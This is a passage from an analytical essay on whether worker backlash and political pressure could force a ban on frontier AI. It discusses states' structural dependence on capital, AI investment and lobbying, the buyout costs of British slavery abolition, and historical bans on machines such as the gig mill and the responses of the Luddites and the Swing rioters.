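A rough model shows the timing problem. Let *x* be the share of work that AI can do as cheaply as people can. Suppose anger is proportional to *x*, the power to strike is proportional to 1 − *x*, and the pressure on a government is their product.

| Share of work AI can do (*x*) | Anger | Strike power | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
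| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If forcing a ban takes a pressure of 0.2, workers can do it only while *x* is between about 28 and 72 percent. If *x* rises by 5 percentage points a year, that period lasts almost nine years. At 20 points a year, it lasts just over two, which is very little time to build an international movement and negotiate a treaty. Sterri and Skjelbred rely on fast job losses to make people angry, but faster losses also shorten the time in which that anger could work. If the required pressure is above 0.25, workers can never force a ban.

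These numbers are invented, and anger and strike power need not change at a steady rate. Strike power could fall early, because employers can bargain harder once they have the option of using a machine. But anger could also come early, because people react to what they expect. Sterri and Skjelbred allow for this when they write of "rational expectations" of automation, and Jedlička goes further, arguing that anticipating very advanced AI could disrupt society before it exists. As in Hollywood, workers do best to strike before the machine works well, but they then have to risk their wages over a forecast.

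A ban could also come too late to prevent the harm that safety campaigners fear. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge the objection that AI may become dangerous long before it has spread widely enough to cause a labour backlash. They answer that each new generation of models needs enormous investment, which will stop unless products earn money along the way, so mass automation should come before dangerous AI. Spending in 2026 counts against this, because investors have been willing to pay well ahead of any mass displacement. According to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Goldman Sachs report, companies worldwide will probably put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending this year, though only 25 percent of American firms use AI.

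### If states no longer need workers

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that automation could take away much more than workers' power to strike. Owners of capital and workers have always depended on each other, it says, and a country's population determined how much it could produce and how well it could fight. In Carvalho's account, the advanced economies built welfare states after industrialisation to stave off socialist revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a basic income. AI companies could also carry out a kind of strike by cutting a country off from systems it relied on. Carvalho presents this scenario as an unlikely catastrophe.

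Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, compares the result to countries that depend on oil. A government that gets its revenue from oil or from AI companies depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their 2025 essays *The Intelligence Curse* on the same comparison.

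*Position* overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, partly to keep them content, while giving them little say in government. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has kept its elections and its welfare state. Rules that exist before the money arrives may therefore last after it arrives. *Position* recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose the incentive, and campaigners could make the same argument for a ban.

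One reply to the claim that people who don't work will have no political influence is that they can still vote. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop working, at least while most others still work and pay taxes. It is weaker evidence about a state that needs almost nobody's labour, because such a state would risk less by ignoring or rigging an election.

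Another reply, that firms need customers, seems weak to me. People without wages have less to spend, and if the state replaces their income, they depend on the state even more. Companies could also sell to governments, to one another and to the rich.

The capacity for unrest is harder to dismiss, because people can still riot after losing their jobs. Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, including that of the Luddites and the Swing rioters. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that security forces with AI would prevent a revolution. That may eventually be right, but those forces still consist of people, who can refuse orders.

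Finally, some jobs will remain, and the people in them may become more powerful. If AI can do everything in a project except the electrical work, electricians can hold up the whole project. But they may also benefit from AI. Jedlička expects workers who depend on the AI industry to join its owners in defending it. The people with the most power to stop AI could therefore have the least reason to do so. The model above does not account for this because it treats workers as a single group.

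### What the labour figures show

American data from late 2026 do not show a fast shock. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the workforce. The workforce had shrunk by 1 million over the previous 12 months.

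The unemployment rate is good evidence against mass unemployment among people looking for work. It cannot show how many people have given up looking or whether AI was the reason, and retirement and lower immigration also shrink the workforce. But the American workforce numbers roughly 170 million, so counting all of the million people missing from it as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent, which would not be a crisis.

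Layoff announcements are more direct but less reliable evidence. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92 percent. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 cuts, or 21 percent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November they blamed it for 20,992, more than sixteen times as many as in October.

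A few large announcements can sharply change this count of job cuts attributed to AI, so a sixteenfold rise in a month does not mean AI became sixteen times better at replacing people. Some announcements describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or leave it unmentioned to avoid bad publicity. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that there is still little evidence of productivity gains from generative AI at work, which is a reason to doubt some of the claims. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so even if every claim is true, AI accounts for less than 1 percent of the total.

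Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for layoffs. This spread matters more to Sterri and Skjelbred's argument than the monthly total, because a broad movement would need losses across many industries.

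Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If that is right, AI is creating a group with a strong grievance but almost no power to strike, since they have no job to walk out of and usually no union.

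Meanwhile, AI is creating work for others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI since 2023 with 319,000 extra construction jobs building data centres. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only cuts that companies publicly blamed on AI, and the construction jobs may end when the buildings are finished. But they suggest that many building workers would lose from a halt in the near future.

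If workers lose bargaining power, labour's share of national income might fall before unemployment rises, because a machine that could replace workers can lower their pay even while it is unused. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the past year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so real hourly pay fell by about 0.7 percent. If output per hour grew at all, labour's share probably fell too, though wage figures leave out benefits. A fall in labour's share would not be enough to show that AI was responsible, because higher profit margins or energy costs could also cause it. It also seems unlikely to lead to protests as quickly as layoffs would.

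The forecasts only partly support hopes of a backlash. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists expect little hiring and little firing through 2027, and larger displacement in later years. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that the layoffs will probably come in a recession, because companies have historically saved automation cuts for downturns. A recession could make job losses as fast as Sterri and Skjelbred want, but it would also be a bad time to strike, because other jobs would be scarce, and many people would blame the recession instead of AI.

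### A ban or a share of the gains

Even a large and angry movement of displaced workers might not ask for a ban. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what they get from their jobs. Most workers said they would leave their jobs if they could keep their current salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. A government with enough money could therefore satisfy many displaced workers.

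Jacobs, who works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, thinks money would not be enough. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared more about purpose, status or the company of others, which a basic income does not replace. This may help explain why earlier automation raised support for right-wing populist parties even where displaced workers could claim welfare. So workers could stay angry even if they were generously compensated. But their anger could also benefit politicians who don't want to stop AI, such as Donald Trump, who has resisted a slowdown.

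The survey also found that people who thought AI was more likely to take their job would accept a lower guaranteed income to quit. Jacobs warns that the causation could run in either direction, since pessimists may both expect less and be more afraid of losing their jobs to AI. Still, the finding fits Piven and Cloward's view that workers who think they are powerless ask for less.

Politicians are already offering people a share of the gains from AI. An opinion piece on ZNetwork, written on the assumption that nobody can stop AI, describes an order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed in May 2026. The order calls for exploring better severance terms, worker ownership and "universal basic capital", which would give people assets instead of benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taxing AI and requiring businesses to give workers a stake. Unions have often accepted similar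 bargains, as the dockworkers did over shipping containers.

A government under pressure has good reason to offer such a bargain first, because it can pay for compensation out of AI profits that a ban would destroy. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan works only if governments are too slow or too stingy to pay. They might be stingy because, as Carvalho argues, elites won't pay people they no longer need. But people who are no longer needed would also have little power to force a ban, and while they still have that power, governments have a reason to pay them.

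## Why governments depend on private investment

A government that hoped to pay displaced workers out of AI profits would need those profits to continue. Political theorists see this as one case of a general problem. Governments get most of their revenue by taxing a private economy, which grows only if people with capital choose to invest it. The structural dependence thesis holds that governments must therefore protect profits, whatever they promised voters. If this is true of AI, a movement to halt it would have to outweigh a very large benefit to governments, and they would defend that benefit even if AI companies didn't lobby them.

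### Lindblom and Block

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, helped found pluralism, the theory that policy comes out of bargaining among competing interest groups. In his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*, he concluded that business holds a special position among these groups. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* attributes this to companies' control over investment, and therefore over the jobs, prices and growth for which voters hold governments responsible. Governments cannot order companies to invest and can only offer inducements, such as roads, tax breaks and research funding. An official who understands this will favour business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

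Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, one of Germany's least populous states. It cost an estimated €5 billion and was to employ 12,000 people at first. The state's Social Democratic economy minister was so pleased that he photographed the site from a passenger plane and posted the pictures. Officials had to change zoning plans, clear forest and arrange to move a railway station two kilometres to accommodate the factory. Environmental tests and residents' objections still delayed the permits, and the factory opened eight months late.

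The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxism in the same year, in an essay Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Block rejected the idea that capitalists govern through a shared plan. He argued that most of them know what is good for their own firm but have little idea what the whole system needs. Officials have to think about the whole system because a slump reduces how much they can tax and borrow and turns the public against them. This gives investors a veto over policy, even if they don't seek it.

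They exercise it through a capital strike, a fall in investment in response to policies that owners dislike:

1. A government adopts a policy, or merely announces it.
2. Investors expect lower profits.
3. They invest less, or move their money abroad.
4. Jobs and tax revenue fall.
5. Voters blame the government, which drops the policy or loses office.

Firms can produce the same political result without organising, simply by following market signals, according to an essay on the state republished by the Union for Radical Political Economics. For this reason, Block thought that conspiracies against left-wing governments, such as Salvador Allende's in Chile, were "basically superfluous".

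Block also described two situations in which investors lose their veto. In a major war, governments control flows of capital, and military orders keep factories busy whether or not investors are confident. In a depression, investment is already so low that threatening to cut it further has little effect. Governments greatly extended their powers in both situations, though investors regained their veto as the economy recovered. Officials have a reason to use these opportunities, since a larger role for the state gives them more power. A ban on frontier AI would need inspectors and perhaps a new agency, so some officials might support a ban to gain that power.

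### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used formal models to work out how far the thesis holds. Frieden and Przeworski, in *General Introduction*, describe an early version in which a single union covering all workers chooses labour's share of output, and firms then choose how much to invest. The union knows that a larger share today means less investment and so lower income later. Unless workers can take over the firms and run them, a patient union does best to claim a smaller share than it could.

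In the model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988), owners divide their profits between investment and their own consumption, wage earners seek higher pay, and the government sets taxes and transfers. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the structural dependence thesis is false for policies already in place, because with the right taxes, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued investment.

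The method is to tax only the profits that owners take out of the business. For example, an owner with 100 in profit can either spend it now or invest it for a year at 10 percent and then spend the proceeds.

| Tax on withdrawn profit now | Tax next year | Owner can spend now | Owner can spend next year by investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 110 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 0% | 50% | 100 | 55 |

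With a steady tax of 50 percent, the owner is much poorer but still gains 10 percent by waiting, exactly as without the tax. In general, waiting multiplies what the owner can spend by

(1 + *r*)(1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁),

where *r* is the return on investment, *t*₁ is the tax now and *t*₂ is the tax next year. If the two rates are equal they cancel out. An ordinary tax on all profits does not work this way. At 50 percent, it would cut the owner's return from 10 percent to 5.

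In the last row of the table, owners learn this year that the tax will start next year. Investing loses them 45 percent, so they take the money out. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the state may still depend on capital while investors anticipate a policy that is not yet in force. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) similarly found that letting money cross borders freely tightens the limits on taxing capital only when investors expect taxes to rise.

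This is a problem for democracies, which are supposed to debate policies before adopting them. Lindblom complained in 1982 that markets punish a country with unemployment "simply because we begin to debate or undertake reform". A government could avoid it by acting without warning, but a movement that needs years of marches and elections gives investors plenty of warning.

### Evidence for and against the thesis

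The most recent challenge is *Class struggle and distribution in the United States* by Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2025), whose argument also appeared in the magazine Catalyst as *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle*. They accept a weak version of structural dependence, that capitalism sets some limits on how a country can divide its income, since no economy can run for long with profits at zero. They dispute a strong version, that any attempt to raise labour's share above some natural level causes a capital strike that soon reverses the gain.

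If the strong version were right, labour's share should stay close to that level. Fiorio and colleagues studied private American employment outside farming from 1948 to 2022. Because total pay includes what top executives earn, they left out supervisors' pay to measure the working class's share. They found short cycles in which higher wages preceded lower employment and then lower wages, as the thesis predicts. But the underlying trend in ordinary workers' share fell from about 60 percent in 1959 to around 40 percent. Over the long run, the share moved with union membership. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani had reported much the same pattern for Britain from 1892 to 2018 in *Class, Power and the Structural Dependence Thesis* (2020).

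The American evidence is weaker than it looks. Labour's share mostly fell, and a long fall is compatible with a limit on how high the share can go but does little to test it. Fiorio and colleagues concede that building their case on a defeat for workers might seem paradoxical, and that their statistics cannot establish causes. In their model, higher union membership is also associated with lower employment after a delay, as someone who believes in capital strikes would expect.

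They are also a little unfair to Przeworski and Wallerstein, whom they treat as leading proponents of the strong version. They quote a passage from the 1988 paper in which extra income for wage earners reduces investment "dollar for dollar". The passage is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the thesis is false once the right taxes are in place, and it probably describes a case that Przeworski and Wallerstein later reject.

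Single cases don't settle the matter either. Chile's economy collapsed under Allende, but he also faced Cold War hostility from the United States. France elected a left-wing government with an ambitious programme in 1981, and work by Daniele Girardi, cited by Fiorio and colleagues, found no negative effect on overall private business investment there up to 1983. But Swank (2013), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found that low business investment went with cuts in corporate tax burdens across 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984, especially during economic crises. Governments seem to respond to investors, but not always enough to give up their plans.

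### From taxing profits to banning their source

All this work is about how to divide profits. A ban on frontier AI would instead end an activity that investors expect to be profitable, which changes the argument in several ways.

First, the tax's advantage does not extend to a ban. The tax leaves investment unchanged because owners keep the same rate of return on whatever they reinvest, but a ban eliminates that return. Unlike the tax, a ban also raises no money for compensation.

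But after a ban, investors could put their money into other projects. An investor who expected a 15 percent return from AI and could get 8 percent from the next best project would lose only 7 percentage points a year on new investment. Investment in the whole economy could recover once people had found other uses for their capital. The lasting losses would fall on assets that are hard to use for anything else, such as half-finished data centres and shares in AI labs. Even these would keep some value if the ban stopped only the development of more capable systems, since companies could still sell their existing models.

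A ban on AI differs from a tax most in the period before it takes effect. If investors respond to a coming tax by investing less, they shrink the profits the government wanted to tax, but if they respond to a coming ban by putting less money into AI, they do part of what the ban was meant to do. Suppose an investor wants an expected return of 10 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year of a ban that would make the investment worthless. The project must then earn about 22 percent in a year without a ban, because 1.22 × 0.9 is about 1.10. With a 20 percent chance of a ban, it must earn 37.5 percent. A movement that looked likely to win could therefore make some data centres too risky to build before any law was passed.

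That would be a capital strike in the movement's favour, but it would have drawbacks. Builders and suppliers would lose work, and the government could try to restore confidence by promising never to pass the ban. Some companies might also hurry to finish training a large model before the deadline, which would speed up the work the movement most fears.

### How much America depends on AI

The strength of the veto depends on how much of the economy would suffer. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth. These categories include much that has nothing to do with AI, and much of the equipment is imported, so the figure overstates what the country would have lost without the AI boom. Furman thought lower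 interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half of the lost growth.

Spending has grown since then, and Goldman forecasts that it will exceed $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. But AI investment adds to economic growth only when it increases. If companies spent the same amount in 2027, it would contribute nothing to growth that year, although it would still support many jobs. A government that relies on the boom for growth therefore needs spending to keep rising.

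Some of this spending is already promised. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when the company expected annual revenue of around $20 billion. Chipmakers, cloud companies and power suppliers plan their own investments around such promises, and lenders finance them. The same month, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, which is easier to do before anyone needs one.

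Households are exposed to AI through the stock market. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A pension that tracked the index therefore had about a third of its money in companies whose share prices depended partly on AI. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dotcom crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth.

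That wealth is very unevenly spread. *The Power of Capital* (Reuss, 2020) reports that in 2016 the richest 1 percent of Americans held 53 percent of stocks and mutual funds, and the richest 10 percent held more than 80 percent. The poorer half of the population got at least 90 percent of its market income from work. A crash would affect most voters through lost jobs, smaller pensions and lower spending by the rich. Losses at public pension funds would spread the harm further, because states and cities have to make up the shortfall when the funds' investments don't cover promised pensions.

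AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, although no major government had banned frontier AI. The fall makes a ban harder because ministers will not want to push a falling market down further, and a company in trouble can ask for help in the name of its workers and suppliers. But it also makes a ban easier, because Block's exception for depressions applies in a small way. If the boom ended by itself, a halt would do much less economic damage, because the investment it put at risk would already have gone. With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, the American economy was far from that point.

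### What lobbying adds

Even without AI lobbyists, a president would worry about growth and pensions, because both depend on private investment. This structural dependence gives companies influence before they do any lobbying, which Block called "the icing on the cake". Stricter rules on campaign money would curb lobbying but would not reduce the dependence. To do that, a country would have to find other sources of growth, or have the state invest when private owners refuse to.

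The AI industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to spend on the 2026 elections. It opposes what it regards as excessive regulation, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta set up its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

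Companies evidently think that politicians still have choices to make, since this spending would be a waste of money if dependence settled everything. But they spend mostly to shape particular rules, such as whether states may regulate AI, and Block expected this kind of lobbying. It is little evidence of whether the industry would need to lobby against a complete halt. The sums are also tiny compared with the investment they protect, since $125 million is about 0.0125 percent of the year's expected capital spending.

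Companies can also influence politics through the people who hold office. Reuss notes that almost 45 percent of members of Congress were worth at least $1 million in 2016, not counting their homes, compared with less than 8 percent of American adults. Legislators with large share portfolios would personally lose money from a halt, and this conflict of interest would exist even if the wider economy could easily do without AI.

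### How Britain ended slavery in its colonies

British abolition is a hard case for the thesis. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire, including the Caribbean sugar colonies, where owners had invested heavily. About 800,000 people became legally free in August 1834, though most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. The state paid the owners £20 million, roughly 40 percent of its annual spending and about 5 percent of national income, and paid the people who had been enslaved nothing. It borrowed most of the money and finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

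When Britain abolished slavery in 1833, it was still profitable enough for owners to fight for it. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because the Caribbean colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Many planters were in debt by 1833, which supports Williams. But estimates of the market value of enslaved people at the time run to around £45 million, and buyers would not have paid such prices unless they expected to profit from their labour.

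Several kinds of pressure combined. Well over a million people signed petitions in 1833. As many as 60,000 enslaved people took part in an uprising in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which convinced many in Britain that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many of the small parliamentary seats that rich planters had been able to buy.

The planters lobbied effectively but had little structural power. If they had stopped investing, most of the unemployment would have been in Jamaica and Barbados, where almost nobody could vote in British elections. Manchester's mills would have kept running, since they used cotton grown by enslaved people in the United States, whom the Act did not free. An AI investment strike, by contrast, would hurt voters in the country that passed the ban. Abolition therefore shows that a state can end a profitable business over its owners'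 objections, but it is weak evidence that a state can end a business its growth depends on.

Compensating slave owners did much to make abolition politically possible. It deprived them of the argument that abolition was theft, and it reassured investors in other industries that Parliament would not simply take their property. Many recipients put the money into other British businesses. Britain also kept its tariffs on foreign sugar until the 1840s, so consumers paid part of the cost through higher prices.

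### The price of a buyout

Britain paid owners about 45 percent of the market value of the people they had enslaved. A government would have to decide who counted as an AI investor before it could buy them out at the same rate. The table uses an American GDP of about $31 trillion, investors' early 2026 valuations of the labs OpenAI (about $850 billion), Anthropic ($380 billion) and xAI ($250 billion), and the stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia in late October 2025.

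| Loss to be compensated | Full value | Payment at 45% | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three labs | $1.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| Nvidia | $5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| Household losses in a dotcom-sized crash | $20 trillion | $9 trillion | 29% |

Buying out the three labs would have cost less, relative to the economy, than Britain paid in 1833. At an interest rate of 4.5 percent, borrowing the money would cost about $30 billion a year. The labs are probably worth much more now, but even if their value had tripled, the payment would be 6 to 7 percent of GDP, only a little more than Britain's. A government could not compensate everyone who lost money in a general crash.

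These figures are for a halt that destroys the companies, so they overstate investors' likely losses. The labs could go on selling existing models, and Nvidia could go on selling chips to run them. A government might also refuse to compensate investors. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the US Supreme Court let Kansas ban the making of alcohol without compensating a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. Courts might treat AI companies the same way, although the companies would certainly contest it.

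A promised buyout would calm investors. In the earlier example, a project facing a 10 percent annual risk of a ban had to earn about 22 percent. If investors expected to get 45 percent of their money back after a ban, it would have to earn only about 17 percent. The government would face less of a capital strike, but more money would flow into AI until the day of the ban, and the compensation bill would grow with it. Britain avoided much of this problem because the ban on the slave trade had already stopped planters from importing more enslaved people. A government could similarly limit the bill by fixing compensation at the value of investments on the day it announced the plan.

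A buyout would also do nothing about military rivalry, which gives a government reasons to keep AI even if its investors are content.

### Businesses that might want a halt

Block's own account of structural dependence gives a reason to expect owners to split over AI, though the theory often treats them as a single group. If capitalists think mainly about their own firms, those who lose from AI have no reason to defend it for the sake of capitalism. Some of Britain's opponents of slavery had business interests that conflicted with it. James Cropper, a Liverpool merchant and leading abolitionist, imported sugar from India, which competed with sugar grown by enslaved people in the Caribbean.

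Some investors already have reason to oppose AI. Shares in software and data companies fell heavily in February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that could do some of what those companies sell. Authors and publishers have sued AI developers over the use of their work, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. Manufacturers that compete with data centres for electricity also have reason to object. If losses like these spread, AI could reduce business confidence, and a government might then encourage investment in other industries by restricting AI.

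But most of these businesses would settle for less than a halt to AI. A publisher that wins a licence fee starts to earn money from AI, much as a dockworker did from shipping containers. Software companies can build AI into their own products. The large funds that manage pensions own shares both in companies that gain from AI and in companies that lose, so they care about their total return and have little reason to back one group against the other.

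The leading labs could be less hostile to a halt than their investors. A halt that applied to everyone would protect them from being overtaken by competitors, and would spare them the cost of training new models while they went on selling the current ones. That may be one reason some of their leaders have felt able to call for a slowdown. Chipmakers and data-centre builders would not benefit in this way, because they earn their money from expansion.

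## How European governments went from banning machines to defending them

From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, rulers across Europe banned labour-saving machines, usually because workers or guilds asked them to. By 1812 the British government was sending troops to protect machines, and Parliament had made breaking some of them a capital crime. The reasons for that change are relevant to how a government would respond to protest over AI.

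### Ribbon looms and gig mills

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx lists official reactions to the ribbon loom, which let one person weave several ribbons at once. Leiden's town council prohibited the loom after ribbon weavers rioted. Cologne banned it in 1676, the Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and Hamburg's senate ordered a loom burned in public. Marx also repeats a story that the authorities in Danzig secretly killed the inventor, but the story is second-hand and may be a legend.

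*Automation and its enemies* (Frey and Rahbari, 2019) attributes such bans to fear of social unrest. Town councils had no modern police force, and their members lived near the people they might put out of work. Many councils also had to feed the poor. They gained little from a new loom, since most of the profit went to its owner.

Guilds, the associations of master craftsmen that controlled many urban trades, gave opponents of machines more regular influence. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes their rules on prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling competitors. Rules on procedures specified how to make each product, and long apprenticeships kept out people with different ideas. In many cities guild masters sat on the council, so they could turn their wishes into law. In 1561, for example, Nuremberg's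 council made a coppersmith promise not to sell his improved lathe outside his own craft, and later threatened to imprison anyone who sold one.

The bans on ribbon looms slowed their spread in some places and moved them to others. Basel's merchants brought looms from the Netherlands in the 1660s, and the city let the merchants keep them over the guilds' objections. Basel became one of Europe's main producers of silk ribbon. The Emperor had to renew the German ban in 1719, which suggests that many weavers were ignoring it.

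England's ban on the gig mill, which Parliament passed in 1551, lasted longer. The machine raised the nap of woollen cloth with a rotating cylinder of teasels, so that skilled workers called croppers could trim it smooth. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, calls the ban "a classic example of successful resistance to technical change". He finds that the authorities enforced it until the late eighteenth century, although some clothiers seem to have used a similar machine under the name "mozing mill".

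The gig mill ban worked, though imperfectly, for more than two centuries, which is good evidence that laws can hold back a useful machine. But the gig mill mechanised only one step in making one product. England could still sell cloth without it, and it gave no foreign army an advantage. Violations were also fairly easy to detect, because a mill driven by a waterwheel is hard to hide.

### The Luddites as a test of compulsion

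The croppers tried the law before they tried violence. As clothiers began to install gig mills openly around 1800, croppers and weavers raised money for lawyers and asked Parliament to enforce the old statutes, while employers lobbied for repeal. Parliament suspended the statutes from 1803 and repealed the ban on gig mills in 1809. In 1814 it repealed the Elizabethan rules that required apprenticeships in many trades. Workers had few other lawful options, since the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 forbade unions and hardly any workers could vote.

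The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Many of them made stockings and lace on knitting frames, machines invented in the sixteenth century. They objected to employers who used the frames to produce shoddy goods or hired people without apprenticeships, and often broke those employers' frames while sparing their neighbours'. *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I* (RealClearBooks, 2023) quotes a London newspaper from December 1811 that reported 900 broken frames, 20,000 people out of work and six regiments in Nottingham. The newspaper blamed machinery for the unemployment, but war had also closed many of the trade's export markets.

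In early 1812 the campaign spread north. Yorkshire croppers attacked gig mills and shearing frames, which trimmed the cloth mechanically, and Lancashire crowds attacked factories with power looms. In April armed men failed to break into William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, where soldiers and loyal workers were waiting. Two attackers died. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

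The government eventually deployed about 12,000 troops. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook account, says this was more than Britain was then using against Napoleon on the continent. That is wrong for 1812, when Wellington commanded a much larger army in Spain. Frey, in a passage that Frey and Rahbari quote, compares the deployment with the force Wellington took to the peninsula in 1808. The deployment still shows how many troops the government was willing to use against the Luddites while fighting a major war.

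In March 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking or lace frames a capital crime. Previously the maximum sentence had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. At York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men for Horsfall's murder, the attack on Rawfolds and a series of robberies. Machine-breaking continued on a smaller scale until 1816, when Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon.

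The campaign failed to force the state to meet its demands. Frey and Rahbari exaggerate slightly when they say that Parliament ignored workers' petitions. It held inquiries, and in 1812 the Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the Lords rejected it. The Luddites did better with employers. Some Nottingham hosiers raised pay for a while, and a few small Yorkshire firms took down their shearing frames.

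These gains did not last. Yorkshire croppers reported in an 1817 petition that the number of gig mills in the county had risen from 5 in 1806 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears from about 100 to 1,462. About a third of the croppers had no work at all. The petitioners had a reason to stress their losses, but the direction of the change is not in doubt.

Weavers who worked at home on handlooms suffered on a larger scale. Mechanical spinning at first helped them by making yarn cheap, as Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) explains. But power looms then displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers within a few decades, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), who report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved in the years after 1806. Power looms cannot explain all of this fall, because Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813. Too many people had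 also entered the trade, and war had disrupted its markets. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and weavers could no longer hope for their wages to recover. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would benefit workers, but he changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

### The Swing riots

Farm labourers in Kent rose up in August 1830, and the revolt spread across most of England. They named their movement after an invented leader, Captain Swing, whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Men had done this with flails, and the work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

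Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots in *Rage against the Machines*. They counted the threshing machines present before the riots using farm surveys and 549 advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farms for sale. They compared the machines' locations with those of more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine breaking and other unrest across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

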